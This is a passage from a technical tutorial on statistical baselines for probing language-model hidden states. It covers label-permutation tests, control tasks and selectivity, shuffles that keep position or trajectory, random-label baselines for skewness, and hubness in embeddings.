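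When the labels vary inside each group, the researcher should shuffle them within groups. Suppose every city has one true statement ("Paris is in France") and one false one ("Paris is in Spain"). Whatever the two Paris statements share appears once in each class, so it cancels out in the difference between the class means. To preserve this, the researcher swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half. Shuffling all 200 labels freely would put both Paris statements in the same class about half the time, and what they share would no longer cancel. In noise data where the city accounts for half the variance, the real labels give a distance of about 6.4 between the means, while free shuffles give about 9. The null distribution is then too high, and the researcher may miss a real effect.

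More complicated designs need their own shuffles. Kong and Li trained probes on 144 prompts in 18 groups of eight, each built around one scenario. For each group, they drew a random renaming of the four labels and applied it to all eight prompts. "Favours" might become "challenges" in one scenario and "unresolved" in the next. Prompts that shared a label within a scenario still shared one afterwards, so the renaming preserved any resemblance between them. It removed only the consistency of the labels across scenarios, which a probe needs to succeed on new scenarios. With the real labels, probes for the three language models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) of 0.654 to 0.659 and got 18 to 21 pairs right. All six p-values were 0.001.

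### What grouping costs

Grouped shuffles allow fewer arrangements of the labels, which limits how small the p-value can be. If labels can be swapped only within each of six pairs, there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. Even a perfect result would then fail a Bonferroni correction for four tests at the 0.05 level.

For most two-class probes, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031, rather than 1/64. Flipping every pair at once swaps all the "true" and "false" labels, and a probe refitted to the swapped labels learns the opposite rule with the same accuracy. At least two of the 64 arrangements therefore reach the real score.

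Drawing more shuffles doesn't help, because about 31 of 999 random draws from the 64 arrangements would be the real arrangement or its mirror image, and p would again be about 0.03. With so few arrangements, testing each one once is better. Shuffling between groups allows even fewer arrangements. Six patients, three with each diagnosis, allow 20, so no two-class probe with this symmetry could get a p below 2/20 = 0.1.

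The limit disappears quickly as groups are added. Ten European and ten Asian cities allow 184,756 arrangements, and the 18 scenarios in Kong and Li allow 24 renamings each, or about 7 × 10²⁴ altogether. Researchers planning a grouped test should count the arrangements before collecting data, because adding paraphrases of the same six facts would not increase the number of arrangements.

### Shuffling only the training labels

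Zhao shuffled all the labels, so the probe was trained and tested on shuffled labels. Kong and Li shuffled only the training labels and scored the refitted probes against the real test labels. This kept the pairs in their test set intact.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, also shuffled only the training labels. They gave language models sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, processes in which an unseen state changes at random and determines how likely each symbol is. An ideal observer would track the probability of each state given the symbols so far, a list of probabilities called the belief. Dai and colleagues compressed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states to their main directions of variation and trained a linear probe to predict the belief.

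A good R² on held-out sequences shows that the probe generalises. Dai and colleagues worried that a flexible enough linear map might fit any target, so they shuffled the beliefs among the training examples, refitted the probe with the same settings, and tested it on the real beliefs of held-out sequences. They moved each belief as a whole, so its probabilities still added up to 1. They plot the result and give no p-value.

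The null value of R² in such a test is usually slightly below zero, because a probe that always predicts the mean has an R² of about zero and one that fits noise does worse. With about 3,277 training sequences (80% of their 4,096) and 243 directions, a linear probe without a penalty would have an expected R² of about −0.08 on shuffled beliefs, so a small positive R² can be a real effect.

Both kinds of shuffle are valid when the labels have no relation to the hidden states, but their results can differ sharply when a relation exists. In an extreme invented case, true and false statements form two tight clumps with no other variation, and the training set has 70 of each. Shuffling the training labels will usually leave one clump with slightly more "true" labels than the other, perhaps 37 against 33. The probe then labels that whole clump "true" and the other "false", so it gets either everything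 right or everything wrong on the real test labels. About 43% of the shuffled probes would score 100%, and the test would give p ≈ 0.43 for a perfect separation.

Shuffling the test labels as well removes this problem, because no rule about clumps can predict random labels. Real hidden states vary in many other ways, so the effect is usually milder, and Kong and Li got the smallest possible p-values despite it. R² is also less affected, since a probe trained on shuffled values makes predictions close to the mean. Still, when only a classifier's training labels are shuffled, a high p-value is worth checking.

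A third option is to keep the fitted probe and shuffle only the test labels. This takes almost no computing time and is valid as long as the held-out examples had no influence on the probe. It cannot reveal a leak, such as the one in the example with 50 coordinates, because it does not repeat the step that caused the leak.

### One shuffled run is not a null distribution

A single shuffle of the labels gives one draw from the null distribution and no information about its spread. With only one draw, the formula cannot give a p-value below 1/2. Some studies still shuffle the labels once, find a score near chance and report that the control worked.

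Whether this matters depends on how widely the shuffled scores are spread. In the comparison of the two dementias, about a third of shuffled runs would score more than 0.106 from the mean if the scores were roughly normal. The real score of 0.670 could therefore look impressive or barely better than shuffled labels, depending on whether it was compared with a run that scored 0.41 or 0.65.

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of probe accuracy on shuffled labels, which is often enough. The team gave language models questions together with five retrieved documents, and trained a probe to tell whether the documents were sufficient to answer, insufficient or contradictory. For 13 models they also trained the probe on shuffled labels. Its accuracy then averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013, where guessing would average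 one third. Guessing on the 1,435 test examples would have a standard deviation of 0.012, so the shuffled-label probes performed almost exactly as guessing would.

Huq and colleagues give neither a p-value nor the number of shuffles, but the gaps are so large that this hardly matters. The weakest result was for a model with 90 million parameters, where accuracy was 0.69 with the real labels and 0.328 with shuffled ones. The standard deviation for that model was 0.024, so the gap is about 15 standard deviations. Every question appears three times, once with each kind of document set, so a shuffle that respects this grouping would rearrange the three labels within each question. Shuffling this way would probably not close a gap of 15 standard deviations, though it might decide the outcome for a gap of two or three.

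Shuffled labels can also serve as a control for interventions. Zhao removed from each representation the direction that the probe used to predict the scores, then trained a new probe on what remained. For the best sentence-embedding model, R² fell from 0.791 to 0.499. Removing a direction learned from shuffled scores lowered it only to 0.789, which rules out that deleting any fitted direction would lower R² as much. A p-value would require a distribution over many shuffled directions, but the difference between the two drops is large enough to leave little doubt.

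### What a pass shows

If a probe passes, its score depends on the labels, and chance and overfitting are poor explanations for it. This supports the claim that the labelled property is decodable, provided that the shuffles matched the experimental design. Failure is weaker evidence that the property is not decodable. The dementia result could mean that there was no effect, or that there was one but the study had too few patients to establish it.

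A probe can pass a label-permutation test by detecting a confound rather than the property the label names, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. In the EEG study, probes identified which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000 for all five models, compared with means of 0.488 to 0.506 with shuffled labels. But the datasets differed in country, equipment, patients and processing, so the result doesn't show which of these differences the probes detected.

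Passing a permutation test also doesn't show that the network computes the property. Zhao trained another probe on simple counts of words and word pairs, without any neural network, and it predicted the scores with an R² of 0.444. That probe would almost certainly pass a permutation test too, so Zhao's conclusion that the tests indicate "robust geometric organization" goes further than shuffled labels can support.

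Passing the test also doesn't show whether the network uses the property, as Kong and Li acknowledge. Dai and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from a different sequence, and checking whether the prediction of the next symbol moved to match the belief for that sequence.

The intervention worked in the late layers of Qwen3-1.7B. In the first three layers, for processes that require a long memory, the probe could already decode the belief with a high R², but replacing the entire hidden state did not have the same effect. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe recovered the belief well, but the intervention failed altogether.

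## Random labels with structure: control tasks and selectivity

A full shuffle of the labels can be too weak a control, because it also destroys regularities that a probe could exploit without finding the claimed property. The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The word "city" is almost always a noun, so a probe that can recognise "city" from its hidden state can memorise the label during training, even if the network doesn't encode parts of speech. After a full shuffle, "city" may be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so memorising its label no longer helps. The probe falls to chance, and its accuracy on the real labels then looks like evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

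### Random tags that a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed labels that are random but can still be memorised. They drew one random tag for each distinct word (a word type) and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "City" might always be a verb and "of" always an adjective. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such a control task. The probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and recall the tag that the word had in training. They drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that always guessing the commonest tag would do about equally well on both tasks. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

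selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

An invented example has two equally common tags, noun and verb. The test set has 1,000 occurrences of words that all appeared in training. Of these, 800 are occurrences of words that always have the same tag, and 200 are of words like "walk" that are nouns half the time.

One probe recovers the word from its hidden state but nothing about its context. It gets the 800 right and half of the 200, so its accuracy is 90%. Another probe uses a single direction that separates most nouns from most verbs. It puts 10% of the occurrences on the wrong side, so its accuracy is also 90%. On the control task, the memorising probe scores 100%, because every word now has only one tag. The single-direction probe scores about 50%, because the random tags are spread evenly over both sides. Selectivity is −10 points for the memorising probe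 and +40 for the single-direction probe. A full shuffle would give both probes about 50% and would not distinguish them.

### The results for ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with 45 part-of-speech tags, and the training set had 39,832 sentences. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers of their own. These are the percentages for ELMo's first layer:

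| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The probes were practically tied on the real tags, but the large perceptrons were much better at memorising arbitrary ones. Cutting the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2 points, so most of those units were unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not help the perceptrons here.

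Selectivity was lower on a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control task attached all occurrences of a word to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A perceptron with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, got 89.0% and 82.4%. (The paper's prose gives this probe's selectivity as 16.7, but that is the value with dropout. Without it, the table has 6.6.)

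They then used selectivity to compare layers. Several earlier studies had found slightly better tagging from ELMo's first layer than from its second. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2, but its selectivity was 26.0 and 31.4 respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify in layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on word identity. This is plausible, but the results don't establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, because its 5.4-point advantage in selectivity comes entirely from control-task accuracy that is 6.0 points lower.

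### The case against control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected to the control task. It gives each word only one tag, whereas a word in real language can have several, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is a look-up table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly. They asked "why should we punish memorization?", since people also learn words by memorising them.

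The description is accurate, and Hewitt and Liang gave nearly the same account of the best possible control score. But the look-up table starts from the word, while a probe must first work out the word from a hidden state, and it is useful to know how easily it can do so. The control labels' lack of ambiguity is a more serious problem, because it can make the control task easier than the real one. The memorising probe in the example had negative selectivity for this reason, although it predicted 90% of the real tags.

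*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) defines decodability as selectivity and reports negative values for two properties of sentence structure, the length of a dependency link and a word's depth in the sentence's tree. Both properties depend more on context than on the word itself, and the word is easy to decode from the hidden states. A negative value here does not mean that the property is absent.

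Pimentel and colleagues' deeper objection concerns what probing should measure. They define it as the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average log loss on new data can't, in expectation, be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

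Pimentel and colleagues also prove an awkward consequence of the argument. If every hidden state is unique to its sentence and position, one could in principle recover the whole sentence from the hidden states, so they contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure only a fact about English, not about the network. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted, and acknowledged that they had no definition of ease. Restricting the probe makes sense again when studying ease of extraction, and selectivity is one crude way to measure the effect of that restriction.

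They instead measure how much more information the representation gives than the word alone, and call this the gain. For BERT, a 2018 language model, they estimated the gain over fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The gain for part-of-speech tags was positive in only five of eleven languages, and always below 9% of the total uncertainty. The true gain can't be negative, so the estimate of −4.2% for Turkish reflects the difficulty of training probes on limited data. For the type of grammatical link between two words, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in every language but no more than about 12%.

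The gain can reveal whether the network uses context, which selectivity does not measure. The single-direction probe in the example would still score 90% if the network gave "walk" the same vector in every sentence, provided that the direction sorted the unambiguous words correctly. A list of words with their usual tags would score just as well, so the probe's selectivity of 40 points is not evidence that the network uses context.

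### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang's abstract says control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a third method, which trains a set of vectors placed in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. If control accuracy measured only the probe, replacing the network's weights with random ones should not change that accuracy.

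Accuracy on the control tags was lower for a random network than for the trained GPT-2. It fell from 74.5% to 7.7% with prompting, from 69.6% to 45.7% with a perceptron, and from 48.8% to 35.8% with a linear probe. Training cannot have taught GPT-2 the random tags, but it evidently made words easier to tell apart.

The two baselines also ranked the methods differently. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the perceptron and 40.8 for the linear probe. But prompting learned the least on its own when measured on the random network, where it got 13.1% of the real tags right, while the perceptron got 47.9% and always guessing the most common tag got 12.6%.

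This result refutes the claim in the abstract, but not the way Hewitt and Liang used control tasks. Their comparison of ELMo's layers relied on control accuracy changing with the representation while the probe stayed the same. However, they cannot attribute the whole control score to the probe, or treat selectivity as a property of the probe that carries over to other networks.

### What selectivity still measures

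Selectivity measures how much better a probe predicts the property than it predicts arbitrary labels assigned to words, with the representation, probe type and amount of training data held fixed. A high value means that memorising individual words is a poor explanation for the probe's accuracy, while a low value leaves that explanation open. Selectivity does not measure how much of the accuracy came from memorisation, because the probe could memorise words on the control task and still use grammar on the real one.

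The comparison requires that training and test sets share words. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes predicted how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and no word or token from training appeared in the test set. The paper argues that control tasks are then unnecessary, since a memorising probe would do no better than chance. In the earlier example, such a split would cut the memorising probe's accuracy to about 50% but leave the single-direction probe's near 90%, if the direction also worked for new words. Splitting by word tests memorisation more directly, but it is impractical for words like "of" and "the", which are few and appear in almost every sentence.

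Applying a control task to new words gives a misleading result, because no probe can predict the random tag of a word that was not in its training data. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the control probe failed on unseen words in the tasks about the statistics of short word sequences. Its score was below zero, so selectivity exceeded the real probe's score.

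Descriptions of control tasks often omit that each word keeps the same random label. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that a control task "assigns random labels to inputs", which would also describe an ordinary shuffle. But an ordinary shuffle reduces held-out accuracy to chance, as it did for Huq and colleagues, so subtracting the control score would only subtract chance accuracy.

Giving each unit a fixed random label doesn't help if the units never recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each test question one fixed random answer from A to D. It reports selectivity above 25% at the position from which the model produces its answer, and below 10% at a position where the model feeds an internal vector back to itself. If each question occurs once and the probe is tested on other questions, memorising the random answers can't help it,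 and these values are just its accuracy above chance on the real task.

Control tasks are also a poor baseline for experiments that delete information from a network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the directions that probes use to predict a property and measures how much worse the network then predicts words. Removing the directions for a control task erases word identity, which is closely related to parts of speech and needed by a language model to predict words. This removal would probably cause a large drop in performance, so it could not serve as a neutral comparison.

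### Positions and trajectories in place of words

Assigning random labels to word types doesn't suit many tasks. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for parts of speech in six languages. They could not do the same for news topics, where a whole article has one label, and saw no obvious way to do it for names that span several words. For those tasks, they used networks with random weights as baselines.

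The idea still applies if the control keeps the regularity that the researcher worries could explain the result and destroys the one she claims to have found. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied it to positions in a chain of reasoning. They had two language models solve problems step by step and saved the hidden state at every token. They then inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label on held-out questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

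States from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this.

In the origin control, all states at the same position had one fixed random label, much as all occurrences of a word do in the original control task. The mean AUROC on these labels was 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, which gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197. The within-position control shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which questions were labelled as successes. The mean AUROC was 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, which gives selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263.

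The within-position control estimates how much position contributes to the real score, while the origin control measures how easily the probe can read position at all. The higher selectivities on the within-position control therefore do not mean that it is a weaker check for the position shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the states are at positions where 22% recover and half are at positions where 12% do. A probe that read position perfectly and nothing else would score an AUROC of 1 on the origin control, because position determines the label there. It would score only 0.59 on the within-position control, and the same on the real labels.

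Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but the sign alone is weak evidence. For Qwen on a task about judging causes, for example, the AUROC on the real labels was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds. Selectivity reached 0.042 only because the control probe scored below chance, at 0.482. As with the single shuffles discussed earlier, a borderline value needs many repetitions of the control.

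A probe that detects how difficult a question is, but nothing that changes along the question's chain, could pass both controls. Each question has only one state at any given position, so comparing states at the same position means comparing different questions. Shuffling the labels among each question's states would test for such a probe, because it keeps the question's success rate but removes the link between labels and particular states.

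In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track a changing quantity, such as how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence of brackets. A sequence's trajectory is the list of correct answers from its first position to its last. The control shuffled whole trajectories, giving each sequence the complete trajectory of another. This preserved how often each answer occurs at each position and how each answer follows from the previous one. Bracket depth, for example, can only change by one at a time.

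Position alone helps predict depth, because every sequence starts and ends with no open brackets. Guessing from position gets 24.2% of the depths right, compared with 9% for guessing evenly among the 11 possible depths. The probes reached 100% accuracy with the real labels, but mean control accuracy stayed between 24.15% and 24.32% over ten shuffles and three trained copies of each network, so the control probes apparently learned only the position.

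That rules out position as an explanation for the probe's accuracy, but not bracket counts. The depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and as Jiang points out, a linear probe can read it from any representation that keeps those two totals. The trajectory shuffle breaks the link between the totals and depth along with everything else, so it cannot detect this shortcut. Jiang therefore also tested whether a probe could read the type of the most recent bracket still open. The test examples were matched on the counts of every symbol and on the last four symbols, so rules based on those got exactly 50%. The probe scored 96.1% at the third of four layers in transformers that Jiang had trained to predict the bracket type, but 54.3% in transformers trained to predict depth from the same sequences.

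The researcher with the statements about cities faces a similar choice. Suppose she has ten statements about each of 20 cities, and that eight of the ten are true for half of the cities and two for the rest. She trains on seven statements per city and tests on the other three. A probe that recognises only the city would get about 80% right by giving each city its usual answer. Shuffling all the labels would put chance at 50%, which makes her 90% look better than it is. Giving each city one random label would let the same probe score 100%, which shows that it can memorise cities but not how much this helped with the real labels. Shuffling the labels within each city preserves the city's share of true statements, so the probe would again score about 80%. She should compare her 90% with that figure, unless she tests on cities that were not in the training set.

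## Random-label baselines for skew and other shape statistics

The researcher's other claim was about shape. The distances from the group mean had a skewness of 1.1 for the false statements and 0.4 for the true statements. Shuffling the labels can test this claim too, but it cannot test claims based on shape statistics that are computed without the labels.

### Three meanings of "skew"

"Skew" can mean the skewness of numbers from one class, such as the false statements' distances from their mean or their positions along an axis. It can also mean an asymmetry between two classes, where one spreads out more than the other or lies nearer to some reference point. A third meaning is k-skewness, the skewness of neighbour counts. A point's count is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours, so k-skewness is high when a few points are among the k nearest neighbours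 of very many others.

Lopsidedness between two classes and skew within a class don't imply each other. For example, if two classes are both symmetric but one is three times as wide as the other, the pair is lopsided although neither class is skewed.

To compute skewness, let m₂ be the average squared deviation from the mean and m₃ the average cubed deviation. Then

skewness = m₃ / m₂^1.5.

The invented distances 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8 have a mean of 2.5, so the deviations are −1.5 three times, −0.5 twice, and 5.5. Their squares add up to 37.5 and their cubes to 156, which gives m₂ = 6.25 and m₃ = 26. The skewness is 26/15.625, or 1.66. Without the 8 it is 0.41, so a single unusual statement can produce most of a group's skewness.

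### Why zero is the wrong baseline

It is tempting to treat any skewness above zero as a finding. But distances are skewed even in data with no structure. The difference between two independent points from an isotropic Gaussian has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance is twice the sum of d squared standard normal variables. Each of these squares has variance 2 and third central moment 8, and both quantities add up over independent coordinates. The factor of two cancels, so

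skewness of squared distances = 8d / (2d)^1.5 = √(8/d).

The skewness is 1.63 in 3 dimensions, 0.63 in 20 and 0.04 in 4,096. Squared distances from the centre have the same skewness. Taking the square root to get ordinary distances reduces the skewness to roughly a quarter of its value when the number of dimensions is large.

A width of 4,096 does not make the skewness negligible, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, …, λ_d, the skewness of the squared distances becomes

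√8 × (λ₁³ + … + λ_d³) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)^1.5.

For the invented variances used earlier (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), this comes to 1.61, about the same as for isotropic data in 3 dimensions. The effective dimension is much lower here than the 48 for the distance between group means, because cubing gives the largest variances even more weight. Taking the square root also removes much less of the skewness than it does for isotropic data in 3 dimensions. A skewness of 1.1 can therefore arise in a Gaussian cloud without outliers or clusters.

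Differences between the classes also arise by chance. For n independent values from a normal distribution, the sample skewness has a standard deviation of about √(6/n), which is 0.24 for 100 values. The difference between two such groups has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the researcher's gap of 0.7 would be 2.0 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 0.04. But her distances are skewed, and sample skewness varies more when the underlying distribution is skewed. If the distances followed a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1, the large-sample standard deviation would be 0.41 per group and 0.58 for the difference. The gap would then be only 1.2 standard deviations from zero.

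The formula is even less suitable for distances between pairs of points. A group of 100 statements has 4,950 such distances, and putting n = 4,950 into √(6/n) gives 0.035. This is far too small, because each statement contributes to 99 distances and one outlier can lengthen all 99.

Unequal class sizes cause further problems. With 20 false statements and 180 true ones, skewness would vary about two and a half times as much in the false group as in the true group. Unequal sizes can also create asymmetry by themselves. Suppose there are 150 true and 50 false statements, and the researcher measures how far each class mean lies from the mean of all 200. The overall mean is a weighted average of the two class means, so it is always three times as far from the false mean as from the true one. In isotropic noise of width 4,096, the distances would be about 7.8 and 2.6. The false statements would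 seem to lie far from the centre, but any other group of 50 statements would too.

### The procedure for a difference between classes

A random-label baseline accounts for the spread of the variances, the class sizes and the skewness of the distances without a formula for any of them. The procedure is the same as the label-permutation test for a probe, except that a shape statistic, such as the skewness of the false group minus the skewness of the true group, replaces the probe's score. The researcher shuffles the labels repeatedly, keeping the hidden states and class sizes fixed, and recomputes the group means and any axis through them after each shuffle. She then reports where the value for the real labels falls among the values for the shuffled ones.

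When measuring positions along an axis, it is essential to refit the axis for each random labelling, because the in-sample separation described earlier would otherwise make noise look like a real effect. The axis should also point the same way each time, for example from the false mean to the true mean, because reversing it changes the sign of the skewness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 random assignments give skewness gaps with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that 161 of them are at least 0.7 in either direction. Then p = 162/1,000 = 0.162. The researcher counts both directions because she would have been just as ready to report that true statements were more skewed. Her gap is ordinary for arbitrary groups of 100. If she had picked layer 14 because its gap was the largest, she would also need to take the largest gap among all 32 layers in each random assignment,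 and the p-value would be higher.

The shuffle tests whether the two classes have the same distribution in every respect, and she already knows from her probe that they don't. This limitation matters more for shape than for decoding, because random groups mix true and false statements from two different locations, and that mixing alone can change the skewness of the distances. She can avoid this by subtracting each class's mean before she shuffles.

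A difference in spread causes a similar problem. Suppose positions along some axis are normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. Neither group is skewed, and the skewness of 100 values from either would vary by about 0.24. Random groups mix values from both, so their skewness varies by about 0.48, and the test could miss a real difference in skewness. Dividing the values in each group by that group's spread removes the problem. After either correction the test is approximate, because the means and spreads were estimated using the real labels.

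### Statistics that never use the labels

Suppose the researcher pools all 200 statements and finds that the distances between them have a skewness of 0.9. Shuffling the labels leaves every distance unchanged, so every shuffled value is also 0.9. Since ties count against the claim, the p-value is always 1. If she mistakenly counted only the shuffles that exceeded the real value, she would always get the smallest possible p-value. Neither p-value depends on the data. The same problem affects the k-skewness of the pooled statements, their effective dimension and the number of clusters found without labels.

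The skewness of 1.1 in the false group depends on the labels even though it is computed from a single class, because the labels determine which statements belong to the group. Shuffling them tests whether false statements are more skewed than random groups of 100 from the same pool. The whole pool may be skewed, so this test can't establish that false statements are more skewed than a structureless cloud.

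To test whether the hidden states have structure that their mean and covariance don't capture, a researcher can draw Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance, process them in the same way, and compute the statistic again. The covariance matrix has nearly 17 million entries at a width of 4,096, but she doesn't have to compute it. She can subtract the mean from each of her n hidden states, multiply each result by its own random standard normal number, add them all up, divide by √(n − 1) and add the mean back. This gives one simulated point, and she repeats it with new random numbers for each further point. If the real statistic lies outside the range of the simulated ones, the hidden states have some additional structure, such as clusters, outliers or a curved surface.

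Matching the covariance is unreliable when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Two hundred points vary in at most 199 directions, so the estimated covariance is more concentrated than the true one. If the real data were isotropic Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, their squared distances would have a skewness of 0.04, but by a large-sample calculation, points simulated using a covariance estimated from 200 of them would have a skewness of about 0.21. A real skewness of 0.15 would then look unremarkable. Estimating the covariance from many more hidden states fixes this, and they are easy to collect because they don't need labels.

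### Hubness

K-skewness is the usual measure of hubness, the tendency of a few points (hubs) to be neighbours of very many others while many points (antihubs) are neighbours of none. On average, a point is always a neighbour of k others, since every point has k neighbours. Hubs matter to anyone who treats a short distance as evidence of similar meaning, because a hub can be close to thousands of unrelated texts.

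Hubs appear even in Gaussian data, which have no linguistic content. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, drew 10,000 points from an isotropic Gaussian and counted how often each was among the 10 nearest neighbours of the others. They repeated this after scaling every point to unit length.

| Dimensions | k-skewness | k-skewness at unit length |
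| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 0.27 |
| 768 | 11.62 | 0.37 |

If every point instead picked its 10 neighbours at random, the counts would nearly follow a Poisson distribution with mean 10, which has a skewness of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The skewness for unit-length points in 768 dimensions is close to that value. For the unscaled points it is far higher, although they form a single round cloud and differ only in their positions within it.

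*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains where the hubs come from. In many dimensions, two random vectors x and y are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is roughly ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². A point with a small ‖x‖² is therefore a little closer to every other point. In 768 dimensions the squared lengths have a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39. If a point's squared length is two standard deviations below the mean, its squared distance to every other point is reduced by 78. This is more than the random variation that arises because the angles aren't exactly right angles, which has a standard deviation of only 55. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs.

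Scaling to unit length removes this advantage only if the points are then spread evenly over the sphere. Nielsen and Hansen found that the skewness returned when the Gaussian had a non-zero mean, and disappeared if they subtracted the mean before scaling. Hidden states usually have a large mean, so scaling alone may not be enough. Even centred data can be denser in some regions, and points in those regions collect more neighbours.

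Projecting real embeddings onto a sphere may only partly remove hubness. Salvy and colleagues measured 17 combinations of datasets and encoders for images or music. Without hubness, fewer than 1% of points should be missing from every list of five nearest neighbours, but the actual share ranged from 9% to 31%. Projection reduced the average share from 20% to 12%.

High k-skewness can also come from faulty data. Nielsen and Hansen found k-skewness between 6.6 and 11.5 in four pretrained sentence-embedding models on a collection of newsgroup posts, 268 of which were empty or contained only spaces. In one of their own models, 10 of these blank posts appeared in the neighbour lists of more than 100 others, and 252 appeared in none. They then applied mutual proximity, a correction that makes neighbour relations more symmetric. For one of the pretrained models, this raised k-skewness from 11.5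 to 15.8, even though the share of neighbour-list places that would have to change to make all counts equal fell from 37% to 30%. Counts became more balanced for most points, but a few large hubs remained, and these dominate k-skewness because it cubes each count's deviation from the mean.

### Hubs in language models

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each passage in three collections of 50,000 short passages. Pythia had a k-skewness of 9.2 to 12.4 with Euclidean distances between passages. The hubs were neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings, so Nielsen and colleagues consider them a nuisance.

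Scaling to unit length roughly halved the k-skewness for Pythia, to between 5.1 and 6.2. It barely changed the values for OPT (between 6.2 and 11.0) or OLMo (between 3.2 and 3.7), presumably because their hidden states already had nearly equal lengths. The paper's table also gives 70.69 for Mistral at unit length in all three collections, which must be an error. Ten passages that appeared in every neighbour list would produce that value, but the largest count in the same rows is 596.

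It is hard to say how much of this hubness reflects language. Isotropic Gaussian points in 768 dimensions have a k-skewness of 11.62, well above the 3 that Nielsen and colleagues suggest is already high. That Gaussian value isn't a fair comparison for Pythia either, because it comes from 10,000 points rather than 50,000 and assumes equal variance in every direction. The appropriate baseline would be 50,000 Gaussian points with the covariance of Pythia's hidden states.

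The same paper describes a different kind of hub that is useful to the models. If one treats the 10 tokens that a model rates most probable after a passage as the passage's nearest neighbours, k-skewness was between 41 and 90. The hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Among the hubs, neighbour counts had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with the tokens' frequency in the text the passages came from. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time on one collection, compared with 28% for other tokens.

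These hubs reflect a sensible guess about what comes next, but k-skewness alone could not have shown that. For Pythia's predictions on the same collection, k-skewness was 60.8 after 512 training steps and 53.0 at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. The model had hubs from the start, but their correlation with token frequency increased as training changed which tokens were hubs.

### Shuffling coordinates instead of labels

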